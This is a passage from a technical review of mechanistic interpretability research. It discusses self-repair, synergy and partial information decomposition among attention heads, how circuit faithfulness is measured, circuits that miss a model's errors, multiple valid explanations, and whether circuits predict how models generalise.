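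Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to circuit research. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head will still stand out even if self-repair hides half of its effect. The risk is greater for borderline components, and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. They advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the residual stream most, and suggest freezing the normalisation or changing a component's output along selected routes only. McGrath and colleagues warn about automated searches that remove components in order of total effect. After the first few removals, the network has already reorganised, so the search's ranking no longer describes the intact network.

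Claims that a component is safe to ignore are the hardest to support. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If three heads could each do the same job alone, ablating heads one or two at a time would not reveal their role.

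## Effects that appear only when parts are combined

Two units can each look useless alone but together determine a network's output, which is the opposite of redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. A reader needs both letters to learn anything about the message, and with both can read all of it. If much of a network worked this way, a researcher could study every unit separately and miss most of what the network does.

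### Measuring synergy in bits

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits that knowing $X$ tells someone about $Y$, on average. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts. Redundancy ($R$) is what either source gives by itself, unique information ($U_1$ and $U_2$) is what only one of them gives, and synergy ($S$) is what only the two together give:

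$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin flips, and $Y$ is their XOR. Knowing only one of the flips still leaves $Y$ a 50-50 guess, so each flip alone gives 0 bits of information about $Y$. Knowing both gives 1 bit. If the redundant information $R$, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the synergistic information $S$ can't be negative, then the first three must be 0 and $S$ must be 1 bit.

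Now suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ are all copies of one coin flip. Each source alone gives 1 bit about $Y$, and the two together also give only 1 bit. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives $U_2 + S = 0$, so $U_2$ and $S$ are both 0. By the same argument $U_1$ is 0, which leaves $R = 1$.

| Target $Y$ | From $X_1$ | From $X_2$ | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
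| XOR of two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same bit as both sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of two independent bits, side by side | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of PID. There are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule for redundancy. A popular rule sets it to the smaller of the two single terms, which here gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But the two sources are independent and each supplies its own half of the target, so most people would say that each gives 1 unique bit and that there is no redundancy or synergy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best. No rule can have all the properties that people want, because some of them contradict each other.

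We can avoid choosing a rule by computing only the difference between redundancy and synergy, $R - S$, which equals $I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y) - I(X_1,X_2;Y)$. But *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) describes a case where redundancy and synergy are equal, so the difference is zero even though the information the sources carry about the target is far from independent.

### Too many combinations to test

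Testing every pair and triple of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would leave out nearly all the combinations. The heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all. The number of terms in a partial information decomposition (PID) grows even faster, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

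Shapley values, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used to rank units, compress all these combinations into one number per unit by averaging its effect over every possible order. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses an equivalent formula that makes it easier to see what the average hides:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{B \ni i} \frac{\Delta(B)}{|B|}.$$

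The sum runs over every group $B$ that contains unit $i$. $\Delta(B)$ is the part of $B$'s effect that its smaller subgroups don't account for, and the formula divides it equally among $B$'s members.

This shows why AND and OR give the same values. With AND, neither unit has an effect alone, so each gets half of the pair's joint effect of 1. With OR, each unit has an effect of 1 alone, but the second unit adds nothing, so the pair's joint effect is −1 and each unit gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The Shapley value adds what a unit does alone to its share of every joint effect, and nobody can recover the two from the total. Computing it exactly also takes a lot of computing power. The 12 heads in a single layer of GPT-2 already form 4,096 subsets, so Bouchaffra kept only the terms for single heads and pairs.

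Scores for pairs can likewise misrepresent effects that depend on larger groups. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* for a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output if the third is random. One family of pairwise scores therefore gives 0 for every pair. Another family spreads the three-way effect over the pairs and gives each a score of +1/4 or −1/4, which looks like a pairwise interaction that doesn't exist.

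### Synergistic heads in the middle layers

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claims about synergy in language models. The researchers studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they studied experts, small MLPs that the model chooses from for each token. The models wrote 100-token responses to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining human life underwater. For each token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector.

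For every pair of heads, they then measured how much information the two lengths at one token carry about the two lengths at the next. Using an extension of PID to changes over time, they counted information as synergy if only the two heads together carried it at both tokens, and as redundancy if each head carried it separately at both tokens. They averaged these amounts over all of a head's partners and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

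In every model tested, the middle layers were the most synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. Untrained networks did not show this, and in Pythia-1B it developed gradually during training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this pattern to the human brain, where synergy is highest in regions far from the senses and muscles.

The synergistic heads also had more effect on the models' behaviour. Ablating heads in order of synergy changed the next-token probabilities more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to a random quarter. Accuracy fell least when the noise was added to the redundant heads.

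Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads, and did five runs for each choice of half. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random half (Hedges' g about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the spread between runs, so a value of 5 can be a modest gain in accuracy if the runs differ little. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do.

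In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a second group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), applied the pairwise measure to five Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models solving school maths problems. Synergistic heads were again concentrated in the middle layers, and removing them lowered accuracy most. In MLP layers, however, synergy rose more gradually and peaked somewhat later in the network.

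These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that the heads are important because of their synergy. Middle layers might matter to maths for some other reason, and a random sample from the whole model includes many early and late heads. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would be a better test. Other researchers have removed middle layers with little loss on many tasks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those tasks didn't require the model to combine much information. This is plausible, but it needs testing on tasks that differ only in how much information the model has to combine.

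### Emergence as synergy

Rosas, who worked on the synergistic core, later wrote *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* with Riedl (Riedl and Rosas, 2026). They propose that AI researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They apply this condition to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI.

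One of their tests takes a summary $V$ of the whole system, such as a group's total error, and compares how well the summary and the separate parts $X_k$ predict its next value:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Suppose $V$ is a random bit that stays the same from one step to the next. If $V$ is the XOR of two independent units, $\Psi$ is 1 − 0 = 1, which indicates synergy. If both units hold copies of $V$, $\Psi$ is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy lowers the score, so a system with plenty of both synergy and redundancy can score below zero.

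This is better than only calling a system "more than the sum of its parts", because other people can check the claim. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and over what time, or which redundancy rule to use. They also note that the results for attention heads cover only pairs of heads.

A system can be emergent in this sense and still be understood through its parts. XOR is as synergistic as two bits can be, yet it is easy to understand. Synergy only prevents us from predicting the output by looking at one unit at a time.

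### Statistical synergy and causal interaction

PID describes which values occur together, but not necessarily what would happen if someone changed one of them. Suppose two units always have the same value, and the output always equals that value. The network might be copying unit 1, or computing the AND or the OR of the two units. Recordings would be identical in all three cases and would show 1 bit of redundancy. But if both units are 1 and a researcher sets unit 2 to 0, the output changes only under AND. Setting unit 1 to 0 instead changes the output under copying and AND, but not under OR. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) argues that a proper causal decomposition therefore has to use interventions.

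The measure that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used captures the mechanism less directly than this example does. It uses the length of a head's output, which shows how much the head writes but not what. It also predicts later lengths rather than the model's answer. Two heads could get a high score because both respond to the same features of the text, even if neither affects the other.

The choice of definition can also change the result. Bouchaffra used a measure based on entropy and found that every triple of heads tested in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama was redundant. This result is doubtful, because the apparent redundancy probably comes from having too few examples. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer scored about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which was the number of examples. The formula gives exactly this value whenever a head's attention pattern is different on every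 example, whatever the heads are doing.

Interventions solve some of these problems. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) shows that if a researcher sets two sources independently at random, redundancy is zero and synergy is the joint information minus the information each source provides alone. If the output copies two independent bits, synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as most people would expect. But synergy is 0.19 bits for both OR and AND, so this measure can't distinguish two units that back each other up from two that are both necessary.

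Aghilar and colleagues measure effects on the output instead of information. They took ten heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of these heads intact or mean-ablated. For each head, they recorded how much restoring it raised the logit difference under every combination of the other nine. They call the smallest gain the head's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the gain with the other nine ablated minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain with the other nine ablated.

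Restoring one name mover lowered the logit difference by 0.24 when the other nine heads were ablated, but raised it by 0.78 in the best combination. This fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to direct them to the right name.

The scores for pairs of heads also fit what the heads do. Aghilar and colleagues scored each pair by its strongest synergy and its strongest redundancy in any combination of the other heads. An induction head paired with S-inhibition heads, which use its output, averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Paired with a duplicate token head, which also signals that a name has occurred twice, it scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy. When they extended the analysis to all 26 heads in the circuit, 204 of the 325 pairs leaned towards synergy and 121 towards redundancy.

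Those counts are a poor guide to the intact model, because each score comes from the most extreme combination, which may have most of the circuit ablated. The scores also depend on which heads the researchers include. Pairs of S-inhibition heads looked synergistic in the ten-head analysis (0.200 against 0.039), but evenly balanced in the 26-head analysis (0.148 against 0.158). Redundancy here can also include harm from restoring a head, which isn't part of its usual meaning. One name mover gave a gain of only 0.15 with the other nine heads ablated, but had a redundancy of 1.37 because restoring it did harm in one combination.

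Other joint ablation studies have found mostly redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating two features together had 74 percent of the effect of ablating each separately and adding the results. For three features, the figure was 59 percent, and no combination showed synergy, a joint effect larger than the sum. But the features in each combination belonged to the same biological pathway, so overlap was likely. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares separate and joint ablation of attention heads and selected MLP units in medical language models. In one model, the joint effect was 24 percent smaller than the sum. In the others, the difference was too small to interpret, which could mean that the units hardly interact or that redundancy and synergy cancel out.

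### Listing only the interactions that matter

The huge number of possible combinations would matter much less if nearly all of them had no effect. Researchers could then list the few important interactions and ignore the rest, much as Simon could ignore most of the heat flow between distant cubicles.

The best evidence for such effects concerns words in a prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random sets of words from a model and records how its output changes. Any pattern of changes can be written exactly as a sum of terms, one for each subset of words. A 300-word prompt has about $10^{90}$ possible terms, but when the tasks were classifying film reviews and matching images to captions, about 200 terms approximated the output as well as the full fitted model did.

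The important interactions were also mostly hierarchical. When a group of words had a large joint effect, on average more than 80 percent of the groups made by leaving out one word did too. A search can therefore start with single words and small groups, then build up to larger ones. Butler and colleagues used at most $8n\log_2 n$ trials for $n$ words, which would be about 8,300 for 144 units.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method that accounts for interactions between attention heads could remove more heads than a purely additive model could. Interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* describes behaviour in terms of sparse groups of neurons that contribute together.

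McGrath and colleagues describe the layers of their model as loosely coupled, because ablating one attention layer changed the contributions of only a few later attention layers. Loose coupling would greatly reduce the number of layer combinations to check. But two coupled layers may contain many interacting heads and neurons, and ablating one layer at a time can't reveal effects that appear only when several layers are changed together.

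Other evidence suggests that a short list may not be enough. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons that compensated most for an ablated head varied from prompt to prompt. Butler and colleagues fit a new list for each input, so two hundred terms per prompt could add up to a very large number over all prompts. They also measure fit as an average over random deletions, so a list could score well and still omit an interaction that matters only in a rare combination.

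Even a very short list of interactions can be hard to find. A three-way XOR needs only one interaction term, but no single input or pair of inputs has an effect, so a search that builds up from smaller groups has no indication of which inputs to combine. The 80 percent figure suggests that such cases are uncommon among words in a prompt, but nobody has shown the same for the heads and neurons of a large model.

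## Whether circuits predict what a network does

Researchers can't test every combination of a network's parts, but they can test one that they think is enough to produce a behaviour. They keep this proposed circuit intact, ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. The test preserves the interactions among the circuit's parts, which avoids much of the trouble with studying parts one at a time. But a circuit can pass this test and still produce different outputs from the full model on the inputs where someone most wants to predict the model's behaviour.

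### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification by three criteria, and most later work uses some version of them. Here, $m(M)$ is the whole model's average logit difference, $m(C)$ is the average when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $\setminus K$ means that a set of units $K$ is also ablated.

- *Faithfulness* means that the circuit does the task about as well as the model: $m(C) \approx m(M)$.
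- *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage: $m(C \setminus K) \approx m(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of units in the circuit.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit has no idle units. For each unit $v$ there must be some set $K$ such that ablating $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's score substantially.

A circuit without the backup heads could still be faithful, but it would not be complete, because ablating the name movers would ruin the circuit's performance and hardly affect the model's. The third criterion includes the set $K$ because of the backups too, since they seem to do nothing until the name movers are ablated.

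Completeness takes a lot of computation to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Much of the later work reports only faithfulness and the circuit's size.

### How ablation and averaging change the score

Researchers usually put faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$, and 1 is the score of the intact model:

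$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the model's average logit difference is 3.5, the circuit's is 2.9 and ablating everything leaves 0.5, then $F$ is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

The replacement values affect both $m(C)$ and $m(\varnothing)$, so the same circuit can get very different scores under different ablations. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26-head circuit at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. Another circuit for the same task scored 1.486 and 1.002 respectively. A score above 1 means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, presumably because the ablation removed parts that reduce that advantage. Since a score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, 1.486 is a worse match than 0.8.

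Researchers also differ on which connections they keep when testing a circuit. Many circuits are lists of *edges*, the connections from one component to another. An edge-level test keeps only those edges. A more lenient source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge on the list. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a circuit's accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher under the source-level test.

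Averaging can even hide prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 logits on nine prompts and the wrong name by 2 on a tenth. Its average is (36 − 2)/10 = 3.4. A circuit that favours the right name by 3.4 on all ten prompts has the same average, so its faithfulness is 1, even though only the circuit gets the tenth prompt right.

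The result also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the ratio. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 4 and 2, and $m(\varnothing) = 0$, then averaging first gives 3/2.5 = 1.2. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

### Circuits that get right what the model gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues looked for real cases like the tenth prompt. They counted a circuit as agreeing with the model on a prompt if both gave the highest score to the same candidate answer, and they reported agreement separately for prompts the model got right and wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

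GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit on these errors, along with circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC goes through a network's edges and removes those whose ablation hardly changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how important each edge is and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning learns which edges to switch off.

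| Circuit | Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (26 heads) | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
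| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of GPT-2's errors. Under mean ablation, every circuit reproduced fewer than that. The circuits usually found the right name whether or not GPT-2 did. All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's output probabilities, so nothing in the search specifically favoured right answers.

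Errors are so rare on this task that overall agreement can't reveal the problem. In a second test set from the same study, GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. A "circuit" that always gave the right name would reproduce none of these errors, but it would agree with GPT-2 on the other 25,775 prompts, or 99.1 percent of the total. The 26-head circuit agreed on 98.6 percent, so by this measure it predicted GPT-2's answers less accurately than assuming the model is always right.

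### Exceptions, and errors that are nearly ties

The gap did not appear in every task. Another task was to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The four-layer model used for it gets about 35 percent of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its right answers. With 14 possible answers, this is far better than guessing, but the match is mediocre on both kinds of prompt.

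A circuit can have a small gap and still predict the network poorly. Switching a hand-made circuit for the same task from mean to resample ablation shrank its gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

Narrow margins between the model's top two answers can't fully explain the gaps in agreement between correct prompts and errors on the indirect object task. If the model prefers "John" to "Mary" by only 0.1 logits, a tiny inaccuracy in the circuit will reverse the choice, and many errors might be this close. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt whose margin was the same to within 0.1 logits, and all the gaps remained. For the 26-head circuit under mean ablation, agreement was still 94.9 percent on the paired correct prompts, against 14.8 percent on the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap shrank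 from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

They explain more of the gap on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit that kept 2 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's edges agreed with 80.0 percent of the model's right answers, but with only 46.7 percent of the right answers that were as close as the errors. It agreed with 54.9 percent of the errors, so the gap reversed once closeness was matched. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, circuits with 5 to 20 percent of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points.

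The automated methods may also have had too few errors to learn from, since only about 1 percent of their indirect object prompts produced errors, but this explains at most part of why the circuits reproduce right answers better than wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. On ARC, where Gemma's errors made up 38 percent of the prompts used to find one circuit, keeping 1 percent of the edges preserved 80.3 percent of its right answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones.

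### What the indirect object circuit left out

The 26-head circuit keeps each head's output at only one kind of position, such as the last word for the name movers, and replaces it with an average everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues recovered the missing errors by adding to the circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one further position, and chose 63.

On the set of 26,000 prompts, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 from 14.2 to 75.1 percent where GPT-2 was wrong, and lowered it from 99.34 to 98.93 percent where GPT-2 was right. The larger circuit matched 137 more of GPT-2's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose by only 31 prompts, or about 0.1 percentage points, even though the larger circuit seems to explain much better why GPT-2 fails.

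Almost any addition helps a little, so the researchers compared the 63 with random sets of the same structure, which reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors. Adding a constant to the score of the subject's name reproduced 20 percent, with the same loss of right answers. Both results are well below the 75 percent reproduced with the 63. The result also held under resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent. However, on 5,200 fresh prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed.

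Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produce wrong answers. Most of the effect passes through the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they fed the change in these heads' output into the name movers of the original circuit, the circuit gave the same wrong answer as the model on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

Part of that change comes from the object being given, which has no obvious bearing on who receives it. In a prompt that ends "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced what the added heads carried from the word "bone" with what they would have carried from "snack". Substitutions of this kind restored the right name in 107 of the 137 prompts. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared if the researchers held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, so the object word must have been acting through them.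 A second, smaller route starts with five heads in the first layer that alter the information about the right name that reaches the name movers. Restoring this route alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The published descriptions of the name movers and S-inhibition heads remain largely accurate when GPT-2 fails. The heads still do their usual jobs, but they use inputs that the circuit analysis had replaced with averages. Someone who knew only the 26 heads and their jobs would have had no reason to suspect that changing "bone" to "snack" could change the name GPT-2 predicts.

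### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Requiring an explanation to reproduce the network's errors makes the test harder, but more than one explanation might still pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many could pass by training networks small enough to list every candidate. One network computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

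In this network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each neuron in a circuit can be interpreted as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, if its activations are consistent with that gate. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent gate assignments, which makes over 45,000 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it might be running. The test is an *interchange intervention*, in which a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 placements that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

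As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

These conditions are extreme because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a perfect score rules out very little. Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection or two that doesn't affect the output. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer behaviour narrows the choice. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why it would.

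How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations agree on every input, either can be used for prediction, just as two dictionaries of features can describe the same region of activation space. But two explanations may agree on the tested inputs and disagree on others. The 26-head circuit and the extended circuit are a mild example, since they give the same answer on about 99 percent of the prompts that GPT-2 gets right.

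Looking at internal activations as well as outputs can narrow the choice. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the activations of one model's variants are easy to tell apart from those of the other's. The score is near 1 if they are indistinguishable.

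The calibration used six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The average score was 0.43 between pairs of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm, although all the models were at least 96 percent accurate. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits. The method assumes that altering components outside the circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged. The 63 additions to GPT-2's circuit show that this assumption can be true for a model's correct answers but false for its errors.

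### One circuit with two mechanisms, and the reverse

Researchers normally choose a task, collect prompts for it and look for one circuit. This assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't.

They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of the boxes. They ran a standard search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the mixed prompts and kept the top 5 percent of edges.

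| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks were useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, with 28 percent of its edges found in both, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 2 percent in neither. A researcher who saw only the high scores could easily have looked for a single algorithm behind them.

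A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two, or the passive voice. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant was as faithful on a second variant as the circuit found on the second, allowing for noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object on a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

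The 7 cases where circuits failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is weaker evidence, because the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and something more.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before looking for circuits. For all 7 of the clearest pairs of variants, this mostly separated the two variants without using variant labels. But the circuits found on the groups clearly specialised in different variants for only 4 of those 7 pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

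*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the opposite mistake, in which circuits look different but do the same thing. The model's task is to copy a word, so after the sequence A B C D … A B C it should predict D. The study ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models, using words of different frequency in the training data. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequencies shared only 37 percent of their combined edges. But circuits from repeated searches at the *same* frequency shared only 39 percent, so the low overlap is little evidence of specialisation for rare and common words.

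The edges found at only one frequency weren't specialised either. Adding them to the edges common to all frequencies raised accuracy on other frequencies 81 to 97 percent as much as on the frequency where they were found. In all but the smallest model, the edges found at most of the frequencies were enough to get at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. ACDC removes edges until any further removal does too much damage, and when several edges can carry the same information, the one it keeps depends on small incidental details.

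To check whether these tests would detect two real mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components.

Comparing the edges of two circuits is a poor way to tell whether they do the same thing. In the study by Rai and colleagues, pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions shared a median of 54 percent of their edges, and pairs that transferred in only one direction shared 55 percent. To find out whether a circuit covers a new kind of input, researchers have to run it on that kind of input.

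### Predicting which rule a model will follow

That answer is disappointing for anyone who wants to predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, because such a prediction is useful only if it can be made without first seeing what the network does on them.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives partial evidence that circuits predict behaviour. Sun divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand and ranked Gemma-2-2B's edges by importance for each kind. The rankings fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Gemma's accuracy also differed between these problems, in some cases by more than 20 points when the two lengths were swapped. This is a correlation, and the rankings required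 sample problems of every kind, so Sun could have measured accuracy on those problems directly, as he did to check the result. But the rankings also give a reason to suspect that the model has no single procedure for addition.

A stricter experiment uses only familiar inputs to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after its partner. The string "())(" passes the first rule and fails the second, and the training data contained no strings like it. All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.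 On the unfamiliar ones, some followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, others did something in between, and a few classified strings by the first symbol alone.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. The nesting rule forbids any position in a string where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string consistently gives such positions more attention than the rest, or consistently gives them less. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32 percent of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

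A fair test needs a baseline, because how a model was trained also affects which rule it learns. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on models they had not used for fitting. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a random model from the nesting group above a random model from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with a new combination of training settings |
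|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models have already been tested, the training settings predict behaviour better than the internal signs do, and there is no need to examine the network's internals. The internal signs become useful when the settings are new. The five general statistics, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string, predicted as well as the head that Li and colleagues could interpret, which means that much of the predictive power doesn't depend on understanding what the head does.

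They repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The right rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that had learned to move the first auxiliary would begin with "Doesn't". The training data again fitted both rules. Having a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would apply the right rule to unfamiliar ones, with a score of 0.76.

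In the question models, these heads apparently don't carry out the rule they predict, since ablating them changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. In the parenthesis models, the effect depended on the type of head. One type always favours the forbidden positions, and removing its attention pattern made models follow the nesting rule less. Another type switches which positions it favours depending on how the string ends, and removing its pattern made models follow the nesting rule more, as if the head had been interfering with the rule.

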